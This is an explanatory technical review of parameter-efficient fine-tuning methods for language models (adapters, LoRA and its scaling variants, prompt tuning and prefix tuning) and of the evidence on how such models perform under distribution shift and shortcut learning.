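# Adapters, Soft Prompts and the Robustness of Fine-Tuned Language Models to Distribution Shift

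## Fine-tuning, frozen weights and shifted data

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. To make the model good at one task, such as answering questions about a passage, developers usually train it further on examples of that task. Full fine-tuning allows this training to change all of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers (also called parameters) that determine what the network computes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) keeps most or all of the original weights fixed, or "frozen", and trains a small set of parameters instead. These may form an adapter (a small network inserted into each layer), a LoRA update (a compact correction to a weight matrix) or a soft prompt (trained vectors that the model processes as extra context).

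Researchers first argued for PEFT mostly because it saves storage. They later asked whether freezing the weights also affects how well an adapted model performs on data unlike its training data.

### The transformer and its pretraining

Almost all the models in this literature are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a vector for each one, and adds a signal for its position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors.

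Each layer does two things. First comes attention. Weight matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens, and the better the match, the more of the other token's value it mixes in. If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key, then

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

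where softmax turns each row of match scores into positive weights that add up to one. This is how the vector for "he" can pick up information from a name three sentences earlier. Second, a feed-forward block passes each token's vector separately through a small network of two weight matrices. Both steps add their output to the vector that came in, so a layer adjusts the vectors and does not build them afresh.

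Pretraining sets a model's weights without labelled examples. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens in each sequence, hid most of those and trained the network to recover the originals. GPT models are instead trained to predict the next token. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers and 340 million weights, and represents each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights.

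### Changing every weight, or none

Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on, among other tasks, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Each SQuAD example pairs a question with a Wikipedia paragraph, and the answer is always a stretch of that paragraph. They added only two vectors to the model, one for the start of the answer and one for the end. The dot product of the start vector with a token's final vector, after a softmax over the paragraph, gives the probability that the answer begins at that token. Training adjusted the two new vectors and all the pretrained weights together, and took about half an hour on one of Google's cloud processors.

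At the other extreme, the model gets no task-specific training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 its tasks purely as text. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the input. A few-shot prompt also includes solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, and the model continues the pattern. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses sentence correction as an illustration, where a zero-shot prompt just asks for a corrected sentence and a one-shot prompt first shows one faulty sentence with its correction. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning, although no weights change. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns something new this way or recognises a task it met in pretraining.

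Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 64.3% with none to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. But at the time, prompting often fell well short of training. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) reports that few-shot GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, while a fully fine-tuned T5, a Google model with a sixteenth as many weights, scored 89.3.

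PEFT sits between these extremes. It trains on labelled examples, as full fine-tuning does, but leaves the big network alone, as prompting does.

### One copy per task

The drawback of full fine-tuning is that it produces another full-size model for every task. Training changes the pretrained weights $\Phi_0$ to $\Phi_0+\Delta\Phi$, where $\Delta\Phi$ has as many parameters as $\Phi_0$.

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) wrote *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* with cloud services in mind, where customers keep bringing new tasks. Fully fine-tuning a separate BERT for each of nine benchmark datasets took nine times BERT's parameters, while a frozen BERT with an adapter for each dataset took 1.3 times. This difference matters more with larger models. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report that one copy of GPT-3 takes 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fully fine-tuned versions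 would take about 35 terabytes. One frozen copy plus a hundred LoRA updates of 35 megabytes each takes about 354 gigabytes.

Besides saving storage, freezing weights reduces the memory needed for training, because common training algorithms keep extra values in memory for each weight they adjust. Lester and colleagues point out that a single frozen model can also handle users' requests for many tasks in one batch, while separately tuned models have to process theirs in separate batches.

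Full fine-tuning remains impractical where resources are limited, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), because its memory and computing requirements grow at least in proportion to model size. LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights, requires less of both. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports that people had created hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters for language and image models by late 2023. Any effect of freezing weights on how models behave on unfamiliar data, for better or worse, would therefore be present in many systems.

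### Data from the same source, and from another

Suppose a developer trains a question-answering model on SQuAD. SQuAD questions held back from training are in-distribution (ID) test data because they come from the same source as the training questions. If a school then uses the model to answer questions about its science textbooks, those questions are out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different source. This difference is a distribution shift.

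TextbookQA draws on middle-school textbooks in life, earth and physical science. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, converted it and 17 other question sets to one format so that teams could train on some and test on others. SQuAD and TextbookQA differ in more than subject matter. Paid crowdworkers wrote the SQuAD questions, while domain experts wrote the textbook ones. SQuAD passages average 137 tokens and TextbookQA passages average 657, which is more than BERT can process at once. The textbook questions were also originally multiple choice, and the conversion removed the options.

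The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "John Elway" and the model answers "Elway", every word it gave is right but it found only half the answer, and F1 combines the two into about 67 out of 100. The T5 model that Lester and colleagues fully fine-tuned scored 94.9 on SQuAD but 54.3 on TextbookQA, so its SQuAD score was a poor guide to how well it would answer textbook questions.

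Not every gap between two test scores comes from a shift, though. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, split the gap into parts. Let $L_S$ be a model's error on the original test set $S$, a sample from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $L_{S'}$ its error on a new test set $S'$ from another distribution $\mathcal{D}'$. Then

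$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_{\mathcal{D}})+(L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_{\mathcal{D}'})+(L_{\mathcal{D}'}-L_{S'})$$

The first bracket covers how much scores are inflated by years of tuning models against the same test set. Only the middle bracket measures the shift, and the last is sampling noise, which is usually small. To check the first, Miller and colleagues built a new test set from Wikipedia using the original SQuAD procedure. Models scored almost the same on it as on the old one, so overuse of the test set was not inflating the scores much.

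### Kinds of shift

Miller and colleagues then changed only the source of the passages. Across more than 100 models, average F1 fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Human scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. The humans were the researchers, who had practised on 500 questions first, so they were not typical readers. Still, their small drops make it unlikely that the new questions were simply harder.

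These are natural shifts, meaning real text that happens to differ in topic, source or period. Period matters because language changes over time. To limit that effect in their Wikipedia test, Miller and colleagues used the versions of articles from around June 2016, when SQuAD was released.

Synthetic shifts are made by editing existing test examples, for instance by scrambling letters to imitate typing errors. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) distinguish these from natural shifts, which they argue better represent the difficulties models face in actual use.

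Adversarial inputs are deliberately edited to make a model fail. The best-known example for SQuAD comes from Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Their program took a question, replaced some of its words with related ones, invented a false answer of the right type and combined them into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and the sentence was added to the end of the paragraph. In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer is John Elway. When a sentence was added saying that Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean".

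When a sentence was added to each test example, average F1 over sixteen models dropped from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 also dropped, from 92.6 to 79.5, but the test used the most damaging of several candidate sentences. With one candidate picked at random, human F1 was 89.2. The models predate BERT, so the exact figures are out of date.

A result about one of the three kinds of shift is weak evidence about another. For example, a model that performs well on textbooks may still fail on text that contains a planted sentence.

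### Shortcuts

A model that scores 95 on Wikipedia may do much worse elsewhere partly because the new text requires knowledge it lacks. It also may never have learned the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on ID test data and fails on OOD data. Such a rule relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't a reliable guide to it.

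A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. More testing on scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed this, because identifying the hospital did help predict pneumonia there.

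Text contains many such patterns. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives a toy example in which every positive film review ends with an exclamation mark. The rule "predict positive if the text ends in an exclamation mark" then fits the data as well as reading the review does, but it fails on a negative review such as "Complete waste of two hours of my time!" The equivalent in question answering is to pick the sentence that shares the most words with the question, a shortcut that Jia and Liang exploited.

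Some misleading features also carry information that a model needs. The word "Titanic" may appear with praise merely because famous films get good reviews, and a model would lose nothing by ignoring it. The word "not" doesn't settle whether a review is favourable either, but a model that ignores it will misread many sentences.

Pretraining seems to help to a limited extent. Slides by He report a test of whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair share many words whether or not the implication holds, so counting shared words doesn't give the answer. An older network without BERT-style pretraining got 49.1% right, a fine-tuned BERT 62.5% and the larger RoBERTa model 77.1%. On a similar test for paraphrases, accuracy barely rose, from 38.9% for the older network to 39.5% for the large RoBERTa. Where pretraining did help, the gain depended on a few training examples that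 went against the word-overlap pattern. Without them, the pretrained models did not generalise to the hard cases either.

### Does freezing the weights help?

The way a developer adapts a model might change how well it does on OOD data, and there are plausible arguments for and against this.

Lester and colleagues argued that freezing the pretrained weights stops training from damaging the general knowledge of language in them, and that a small add-on has less room to memorise the quirks of one dataset. Brown and colleagues had raised a related worry about fine-tuning, that the risk of exploiting spurious correlations grows as the model becomes more expressive and the training data narrower. For example, fine-tuning all 11 billion weights of the largest T5 on the 86,588 questions in the SQuAD training set that Fisch and colleagues prepared means adjusting over 100,000 weights per question.

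Shortcuts tend to be simple, which weakens this argument. A rule about exclamation marks or shared words doesn't need billions of weights, and a frozen model that already represents punctuation may need only a slight change to start relying on it. Training the add-on also uses the same examples and objective as full fine-tuning. If a shortcut fits those examples, they contain nothing that favours the intended rule.

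Evidence from in-context learning suggests that this is possible. Slides by He describe an experiment in which every example in GPT-3's prompt contained a planted feature, such as a punctuation mark, that perfectly predicted the label. GPT-3 then did much worse on test sentences where the feature predicted the wrong label, although its weights had not changed. The effect was smaller when the labels were the words "Positive" and "Negative" instead of the digits 1 and 0. The experiment shows that frozen weights are not a sufficient defence, but it doesn't settle the matter for PEFT, because a prompt is not a trained add-on.

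It is also doubtful that full fine-tuning wipes out general knowledge entirely. The BERT and RoBERTa models that beat the older network on the sentence-implication test had undergone ordinary fine-tuning, and evidently kept much of the benefit of pretraining. Measurements are still needed to determine how much OOD performance each method keeps, and whether any advantage exceeds what the model's ID score would predict (an excess called effective robustness).

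## Adapters and low-rank updates

An adapter modifies the vectors passing through the network, while LoRA modifies the weight matrices that produce those vectors. Each method also has its own settings, and researchers' choice of settings can affect how it compares with full fine-tuning.

### Inside an adapter

The adapter that Houlsby and colleagues designed for BERT takes a token's vector $h$ and replaces it with

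$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\,f(W_{\text{down}}\,h)$$

Suppose $h$ contains $d$ numbers. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ has $m$ rows and $d$ columns, so multiplying by it projects $h$ down to $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much smaller than $d$. A nonlinearity $f$ then changes each of these numbers separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, and it projects the result back up to $d$ numbers. Finally, the adapter adds these to the original $h$. (The full design also adds a trainable constant after each multiplication.)

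In the larger BERT, $d$ is 1,024, and Houlsby and colleagues tried widths $m$ of 8, 64 and 256. The narrow middle keeps the adapter small but also limits what it can do, because apart from the constant, the correction is always a weighted sum of the $m$ columns of $W_{\text{up}}$.

For example, suppose $d=3$, $m=1$ and the nonlinearity is ReLU. Let $h=(2,1,3)$, let $W_{\text{down}}$ be the row $(1,-2,1)$ and let $W_{\text{up}}$ be the column $(0.1,0,-0.2)$. Projecting down gives $2-2+3=3$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Projecting up gives $(0.3,0,-0.6)$, and adding $h$ gives $(2.3,1,2.4)$. For another token with $h=(1,2,1)$, projecting down gives $1-4+1=-2$. ReLU turns this into zero, so the adapter doesn't change the second token's vector.

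Training starts with the entries of both matrices close to zero. If every entry in the example were 0.01, the adapter would turn $(2,1,3)$ into $(2.0006,1.0006,3.0006)$. The adapted model therefore starts out computing almost the same thing as the pretrained model. A large random correction would give the later layers vectors very unlike those they received in pretraining, and because these layers are frozen, training could not adjust them to compensate.

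Houlsby and colleagues drew the adapters' initial weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. They also tried standard deviations from $10^{-7}$ to 1 on two tasks. Scores were stable at 0.01 and below but fell when the standard deviation was too large. They warn that a model may fail to train if it starts too far from the identity function.

### Two adapters per layer, or one

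Houlsby and colleagues put one adapter after the attention step in each layer and another after the feed-forward step. Each adapter processes its step's output before the layer adds the result to the incoming vector. For each task, they also trained a new output layer and the parameters of layer normalisation, which rescales each vector. Training the normalisation parameters alone did not work well. It lowered performance by about 4% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another.

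"Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP" (Houlsby et al., 2019) also tested several other designs, including adapters with more layers, adapters with different nonlinearities and adapters that ran in parallel with the model's main layers. None did noticeably better, so the paper recommended the simple bottleneck adapter.

*AdapterFusion* (Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues, 2020) used an adapter with half as many parameters. According to *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024), this design keeps only the adapter after the feed-forward step. On 16 language tasks with the smaller BERT, it averaged 76.05% accuracy, against 76.32% for the two-adapter design and 75.51% for full fine-tuning. The difference between the two adapter designs is too small to mean much. The single adapter was ahead by 1.4 points on RTE, a small dataset, but scores on it had a standard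 deviation of almost 2 points. The second adapter seems to add little accuracy for its extra parameters.

### The GLUE result

Houlsby and colleagues tested adapters on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks. With the larger BERT model, adapters averaged 80.0 and full fine-tuning averaged 80.4, but adapters trained only 3.6% as many parameters per task. They chose the adapter width separately for each task and kept whichever of five runs did best on validation data. With the width fixed at 64, the average was 79.6.

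Results on individual tasks varied around the average. On one version of MNLI, adapters scored 84.9 and full fine-tuning 86.7, while on RTE, the smallest dataset, adapters scored 71.5 and full fine-tuning 70.1. Over 17 further classification tasks with the smaller BERT, adapters averaged 73.3% and full fine-tuning 73.7%. On SQuAD, the best F1 score was 90.4 for adapters and 90.7 for full fine-tuning, and even adapters with a width of 2 reached 89.9.

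All of these are ID results, which a model could also get by learning shortcuts.

Houlsby and colleagues also removed adapters from trained models to find out which ones mattered. Removing those in any single layer lowered accuracy by at most 2%. Removing all of them reduced MNLI accuracy to 37%, the score a model gets by always giving the most common answer. The adapters in the lowest five layers made almost no difference on MNLI. The adapted model therefore did much of its early processing as the pretrained model would, which is consistent with the idea that freezing preserves general knowledge of language.

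### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

LoRA adds no new step to the network. It replaces a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, so their product $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank of the update is $r$, and the constant $\alpha$ sets its size.

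The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. A typical weight matrix has a high rank, but $BA$ has a rank of at most $r$. Hu and colleagues proposed LoRA on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a task requires only a low-rank change to its weights.

For example, take $r=1$, $\alpha=2$ and

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\-0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

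For the input $x=(3,1)$, the frozen matrix gives $W_0x=(5,1)$. In the LoRA branch, $Ax=3+2=5$. Multiplying by $B$ gives $(0.5,-0.5)$, and scaling by $\alpha/r=2$ gives $(1,-1)$. The sum of the two branches is $(6,0)$. Because the update has rank 1, it can only shift the output parallel to $(1,-1)$ for any input.

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the model starts out exactly equal to the pretrained one, where an adapter is only approximately so. Setting both matrices to zero would not work. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, meaning how much the loss would change with each entry of $W$. Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization*, write out the gradients for the two factors:

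$$\nabla_B=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^T,\qquad \nabla_A=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^T G$$

Because $B$ starts at zero, the gradient for $A$ is also zero, so the first step changes only $B$. Later steps can change both. If $A$ also started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

### Which matrices, what rank and what alpha

Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), and in most experiments only to the query and value matrices. They left the feed-forward matrices frozen for simplicity and to save parameters.

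"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" compared ways of dividing a fixed number of tuned parameters among GPT-3's attention matrices, and found that small updates to several matrices worked better than a larger update to one. On WikiSQL, where the model turns a question into a database query, adapting only the query matrices at rank 8 gave about 70% accuracy. Adapting the query and value matrices at rank 4 gave 73.7%, as did spreading the parameters over all four types of matrix.

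Later work found that LoRA performs worse when it leaves out the feed-forward matrices. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, reports that on Llama and Qwen models, LoRA on attention alone did clearly worse than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices alone. The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, attention-only LoRA at rank 256 trained 0.25 billion parameters and still did worse than feed-forward LoRA at rank 128, which trained 0.24 billion. Applying LoRA to both brought no further benefit over the feed-forward matrices alone. A study that uses the original attention-only setup may therefore underestimate LoRA.

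Rank seemed to matter surprisingly little at first. GPT-3 with adapted query and value weights scored 73.4% on WikiSQL at rank 1, 73.7% at rank 4 and 73.5% at rank 64, with random variation of about half a point. Hu and colleagues cautioned that this would not hold for every task, since a task in a language the model had not seen in pretraining, for instance, might require a much larger change.

The amount of training data appears to be part of the explanation. When Thinking Machines Lab varied the rank from 1 to 512, low-rank runs kept up with full fine-tuning for a while and then fell behind, and higher ranks kept up for longer. The lab interprets this to mean that a LoRA update has a limited capacity, which a large dataset can exhaust.

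Under Adam, a standard training algorithm, changing the constant $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Hu and colleagues therefore set $\alpha$ to the first rank they tried and did not tune it. They divided by $r$ so that they would not have to retune the learning rate whenever they changed the rank.

With these settings, LoRA did well against the alternatives on GPT-3, again in ID evaluation. It scored between 73.4% and 74.0% on WikiSQL, depending on the number of trainable parameters, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning and 71.9% to 73.2% for Houlsby-style adapters. On MNLI it reached 91.7%, ahead of full fine-tuning at 89.5% and about level with the larger adapters at 91.5%.

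### Merging

Once training is over, a developer can calculate $W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ and store the result as an ordinary weight matrix. In the example above, this gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&2.4\\-0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $(3,1)$ gives $(6,0)$, as before. The merged model has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed. The developer can recover $W_0$ by subtracting the update. Apart from rounding, merging doesn't change the model's answers, so it doesn't affect robustness.

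An adapter cannot be folded into the weights in this way because of its nonlinearity. If a matrix turns $h$ into $y$, it must turn $-h$ into $-y$. The adapter in the earlier example turns $(2,1,3)$ into $(2.3,1,2.4)$. But for $(-2,-1,-3)$, projecting down gives $-3$, which ReLU turns into zero, so the vector comes out unchanged rather than as the $(-2.3,-1,-2.4)$ that a matrix would have to give. Without the nonlinearity, the adapter would be another matrix multiplication, and a developer could combine it with the one before it.

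An adapter's extra steps remain in the finished model, and the hardware must run them in sequence with the other layers. Hu and colleagues measured the resulting delay on a medium-sized GPT-2. For a single input of 128 tokens, Houlsby-style adapters raised the processing time by 30%, from 19.8 to 25.8 milliseconds. For a batch of 32 inputs with 512 tokens each, the increase was only 3%, because the hardware was already busy.

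A merged model contains the update for only one task, so a service that needs to batch requests for different tasks can keep the LoRA updates separate instead. According to Thinking Machines Lab, modern serving software supports this.

### Rank-stabilised scaling

Kalajdzievski (2023) argued in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* that dividing $\alpha$ by $r$ weakens high-rank updates too much, and that the divisor should be $\sqrt r$.

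The first training step shows why. Write $\gamma$ for the scaling factor, whatever it is, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Plain gradient descent moves $B$ from zero to $-\eta\gamma GA^T$, so the weights change by

$$\gamma BA=-\eta\gamma^2\,G A^TA$$

The entries of $A$ are random, with a variance $\sigma^2$ that doesn't depend on the rank. On average, $A^TA$ is then $r\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, and the average change is

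$$-\eta\,\gamma^2 r\,\sigma^2\,G$$

Only $\gamma^2r$ depends on the rank. Setting $\gamma=\alpha/r$ makes $\gamma^2r$ equal to $\alpha^2/r$, which shrinks as the rank grows, while setting $\gamma=\alpha/\sqrt r$ keeps it at $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha=16$, for example, raising the rank from 4 to 64 lowers $\alpha/r$ from 4 to 0.25, so $\gamma^2r$ falls from 64 to 4 under the first scaling. Under the second, $\alpha/\sqrt r$ falls from 8 to 2 and $\gamma^2r$ stays at 256.

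Kalajdzievski proved more generally that, for very large ranks, only a scaling factor proportional to $1/\sqrt r$ keeps both the outputs and the gradients from exploding or vanishing. To test this, Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction examples at ranks from 4 to 2,048. Every rank ended up at about the same loss with the usual scaling, but higher ranks reached a lower loss with the square-root scaling. This suggests that the scaling may partly explain why higher ranks didn't seem to help in the GPT-3 experiments.

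The case for the square root is weaker under Adam. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so $\gamma$ largely cancels out of the first change to $B$. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms, and Thinking Machines Lab points out that each has the same expected value after the first step. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, so early training looks the same at every rank. Dividing by $\sqrt r$ makes the early changes larger at high ranks.

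Kalajdzievski's main experiment used a variant of Adam with one learning rate for all ranks, so larger steps could account for some of the improvement. Kalajdzievski also tried other learning rates for ordinary LoRA at rank 4, and none matched the high-rank results, which is good evidence that the extra rank helped. But ordinary scaling might do as well at high rank with a higher learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab found that higher ranks improved results under ordinary scaling when it tuned the learning rate for each rank.

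Both conventions are in use, so reported settings are easy to misread. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) used rank 16 and $\alpha=64$, and divided $\alpha$ by the square root of the rank, which multiplies the update by 16. Dividing by the rank itself, as in the original formula, would multiply it by 4.

### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

LoRA is by far the most common of these methods. *Beyond LoRA* (2026), from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, reports on a sample of 20,834 model descriptions on the company's site that mention exactly one PEFT method. Of these, 20,509 (98.4%) mention LoRA, and all other methods combined account for the remaining 325. The sample includes only models that people chose to share and describe, so it is weak evidence of what companies do privately.

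Much of the early evidence on robustness comes from adapters and soft prompts, but developers who use PEFT today are most likely using LoRA. Results for one method may not apply to another because the methods change the model in different ways.

Adapters and soft prompts still feature in research. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, list them with LoRA as the main kinds of PEFT and cite a survey that counted more than 100 variants. Many recent variants modify LoRA. AdaLoRA distributes rank unevenly across layers, LoRA+ trains $A$ and $B$ at different learning rates, PiSSA starts from the strongest components of the pretrained weights, and DoRA treats the size and direction of the weights separately.

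The gains from such changes can be small. Ouyang and colleagues compared several variants at rank 8 on six GLUE tasks with the smaller RoBERTa model. Ordinary LoRA averaged 83.4, DoRA and PiSSA 83.6, and LoRA with square-root scaling 83.8, while full fine-tuning averaged 85.2. Their own method reached 85.3, but it also updates the pretrained weights directly rather than keeping them frozen.

Whether ordinary LoRA trails full fine-tuning on ID data depends partly on tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found no gap on small and medium-sized datasets when it applied LoRA to every layer and chose the learning rate separately for each method. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. Alderete and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models to recognise unsafe prompts, and full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 points when the learning rates were fixed in advance. The gap closed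 on their BERT-like model when they used the same search to choose the rates for both methods.

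## Soft prompts: prompt tuning and prefix tuning

Adapters and LoRA change what a model's layers compute. A soft prompt leaves the layers unchanged and gives them extra vectors to process along with the text, much as a user might type an instruction before a question. Prompt tuning adds these vectors only at the model's input, while prefix tuning adds separate vectors at every layer.

### How prompt tuning works

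A written prompt can use only the vectors that the model stores for the tokens in its vocabulary. Prompt tuning, which Lester and colleagues developed on T5, allows any vector. Suppose the input has $n$ tokens and each token's vector contains $e$ numbers. Looking up these vectors gives a matrix $X_e$ with $n$ rows and $e$ columns. Prompt tuning joins it to a trainable matrix $P_e$ with $p$ rows:

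$$[P_e;X_e]\in\mathbb{R}^{(p+n)\times e}$$

The frozen model then processes all $p+n$ rows as if they were a text of that length. Training sends the error signal back through every layer but updates only $P_e$. T5 outputs the name of the class as text, so a classification task doesn't need a new output layer.

Prompting with any vector gives more control over a model's output than choosing tokens. Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), tried each of the 32,000 tokens in a LLaMA model's vocabulary as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. With a single free vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token outputs, and they did not search for all of them.

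A drawback of soft prompts is that people can't read them. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary tokens closest to each trained vector. Some formed groups with similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, often lay near words like "science" and "technology", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions concern nature or science. But the nearest words made little sense when read in order. Inspecting a soft prompt is therefore a poor way to find out whether it relies on a shortcut.

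### Length, starting values and pretraining

Lester and colleagues varied one setting at a time on five sizes of T5, from 77 million to 11 billion weights. Their default prompt had 100 vectors.

The prompt lengths tested were 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most models needed more than one vector to do well, but using more than 20 brought only small gains, and using more than 100 seemed to hurt the larger models slightly. The largest model did well even with a single vector.

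They also compared three ways to initialise the prompt: random numbers, the vectors of common vocabulary tokens, and the vectors of the class names that the model should output. Class names worked best. The choice made a large difference to the smaller models and none to the largest.

The third setting was the frozen model's pretraining. T5 originally learned to fill in missing stretches of text. Special markers replaced these stretches in its training inputs, and the model had to output the missing text with markers between the stretches. Its pretraining therefore included no inputs or outputs without markers. Full fine-tuning easily overrides the resulting tendency to output markers, but a prompt can't change the weights that cause it. Lester and colleagues therefore trained T5 to continue ordinary text for up to 100,000 more steps, a tenth as many as in its original pretraining. They did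 this once and used the resulting model for every task.

This language-model adaptation helped at every size. Without it, only two of the five models worked well. The middle sizes scored 0% on many tasks because they never produced a valid class name, and instead copied part of the input or returned nothing. Three repeated runs gave similar scores, so chance doesn't explain the failures. Adding a marker to the target answers, to make them look more like the pretraining data, barely helped. The largest model again did well under all conditions.

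### The match at 11 billion weights

With the default settings, prompt tuning trailed full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE for small models and caught up as the models grew. At 11 billion weights, it matched even a stronger baseline in which Lester and colleagues fully fine-tuned one model on all the tasks together. A prompt-tuned T5 with 783 million weights also beat few-shot GPT-3, which is over 220 times larger.

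The comparison looks reasonably fair, since Lester and colleagues ran 40 trials to choose settings for prompt tuning and 37 for full fine-tuning. But they reported scores on the same development data they used to decide when to stop training, which tends to make scores a little too high.

Small prompts also make it practical to combine several solutions to one task. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts per task on the largest T5 and took a majority vote of their predictions. The vote scored 91.3 on SuperGLUE, compared with an average of 90.5 for the individual prompts. A single model can process five copies of a question, each with a different prompt, in one batch, while five fully fine-tuned models would each take up 42 gigabytes.

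SuperGLUE tasks mostly require short answers, and prompt tuning did much worse when smaller models had to write longer text. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma et al., 2021) tested it on BART, an encoder-decoder model like T5. On news summarisation, prompt tuning scored 15.98 and full fine-tuning 21.94 on ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of adjacent words a summary shares with a human-written one. On English-to-Romanian translation, prompt tuning scored 21.0 and full fine-tuning 37.3 on BLEU, a similar measure of overlap with reference texts. These results are compatible with the match at 11 billion weights, but they show that it doesn't extend to the small models used in much of the early research.

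### Prefix tuning: vectors at every layer

Li and Liang (2021) observed in *Prefix-Tuning* that the right context can steer a language model. For example, a model will give "Obama" a high probability after "Barack". They wanted to find a context that would steer a model through a whole task, such as turning a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence.

In a transformer, earlier text affects later tokens through the keys and values that each layer computes for it. Prefix tuning trains these keys and values directly. Let $h_i$ stand for all the keys and values at position $i$, across every layer. Then

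$$h_i=\begin{cases}P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if } i \text{ is in the prefix}\\ \text{LM}_\phi(z_i,h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At each prefix position, $h_i$ is a row of the trained matrix $P_\theta$. For a real token $z_i$, the frozen network computes $h_i$ from the token and everything before it, including the prefix. A soft prompt at the input layer also produces keys and values in the higher layers, but the frozen weights derive these from the prompt, whereas prefix tuning can set them freely during training.

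Training $P_\theta$ directly turned out to be unstable. Results were very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values, and the final scores were slightly lower. Li and Liang therefore gave each prefix position a shorter vector, of 512 numbers for the table task, and trained an auxiliary feed-forward network to expand it into the full row:

$$P_\theta[i,:]=\text{MLP}_\theta(P'_\theta[i,:])$$

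After training, prefix tuning computes $P_\theta$ once, saves it and discards the auxiliary network. The network adds many parameters during training but none to the finished prefix. Prompt tuning on T5 didn't need an auxiliary network.

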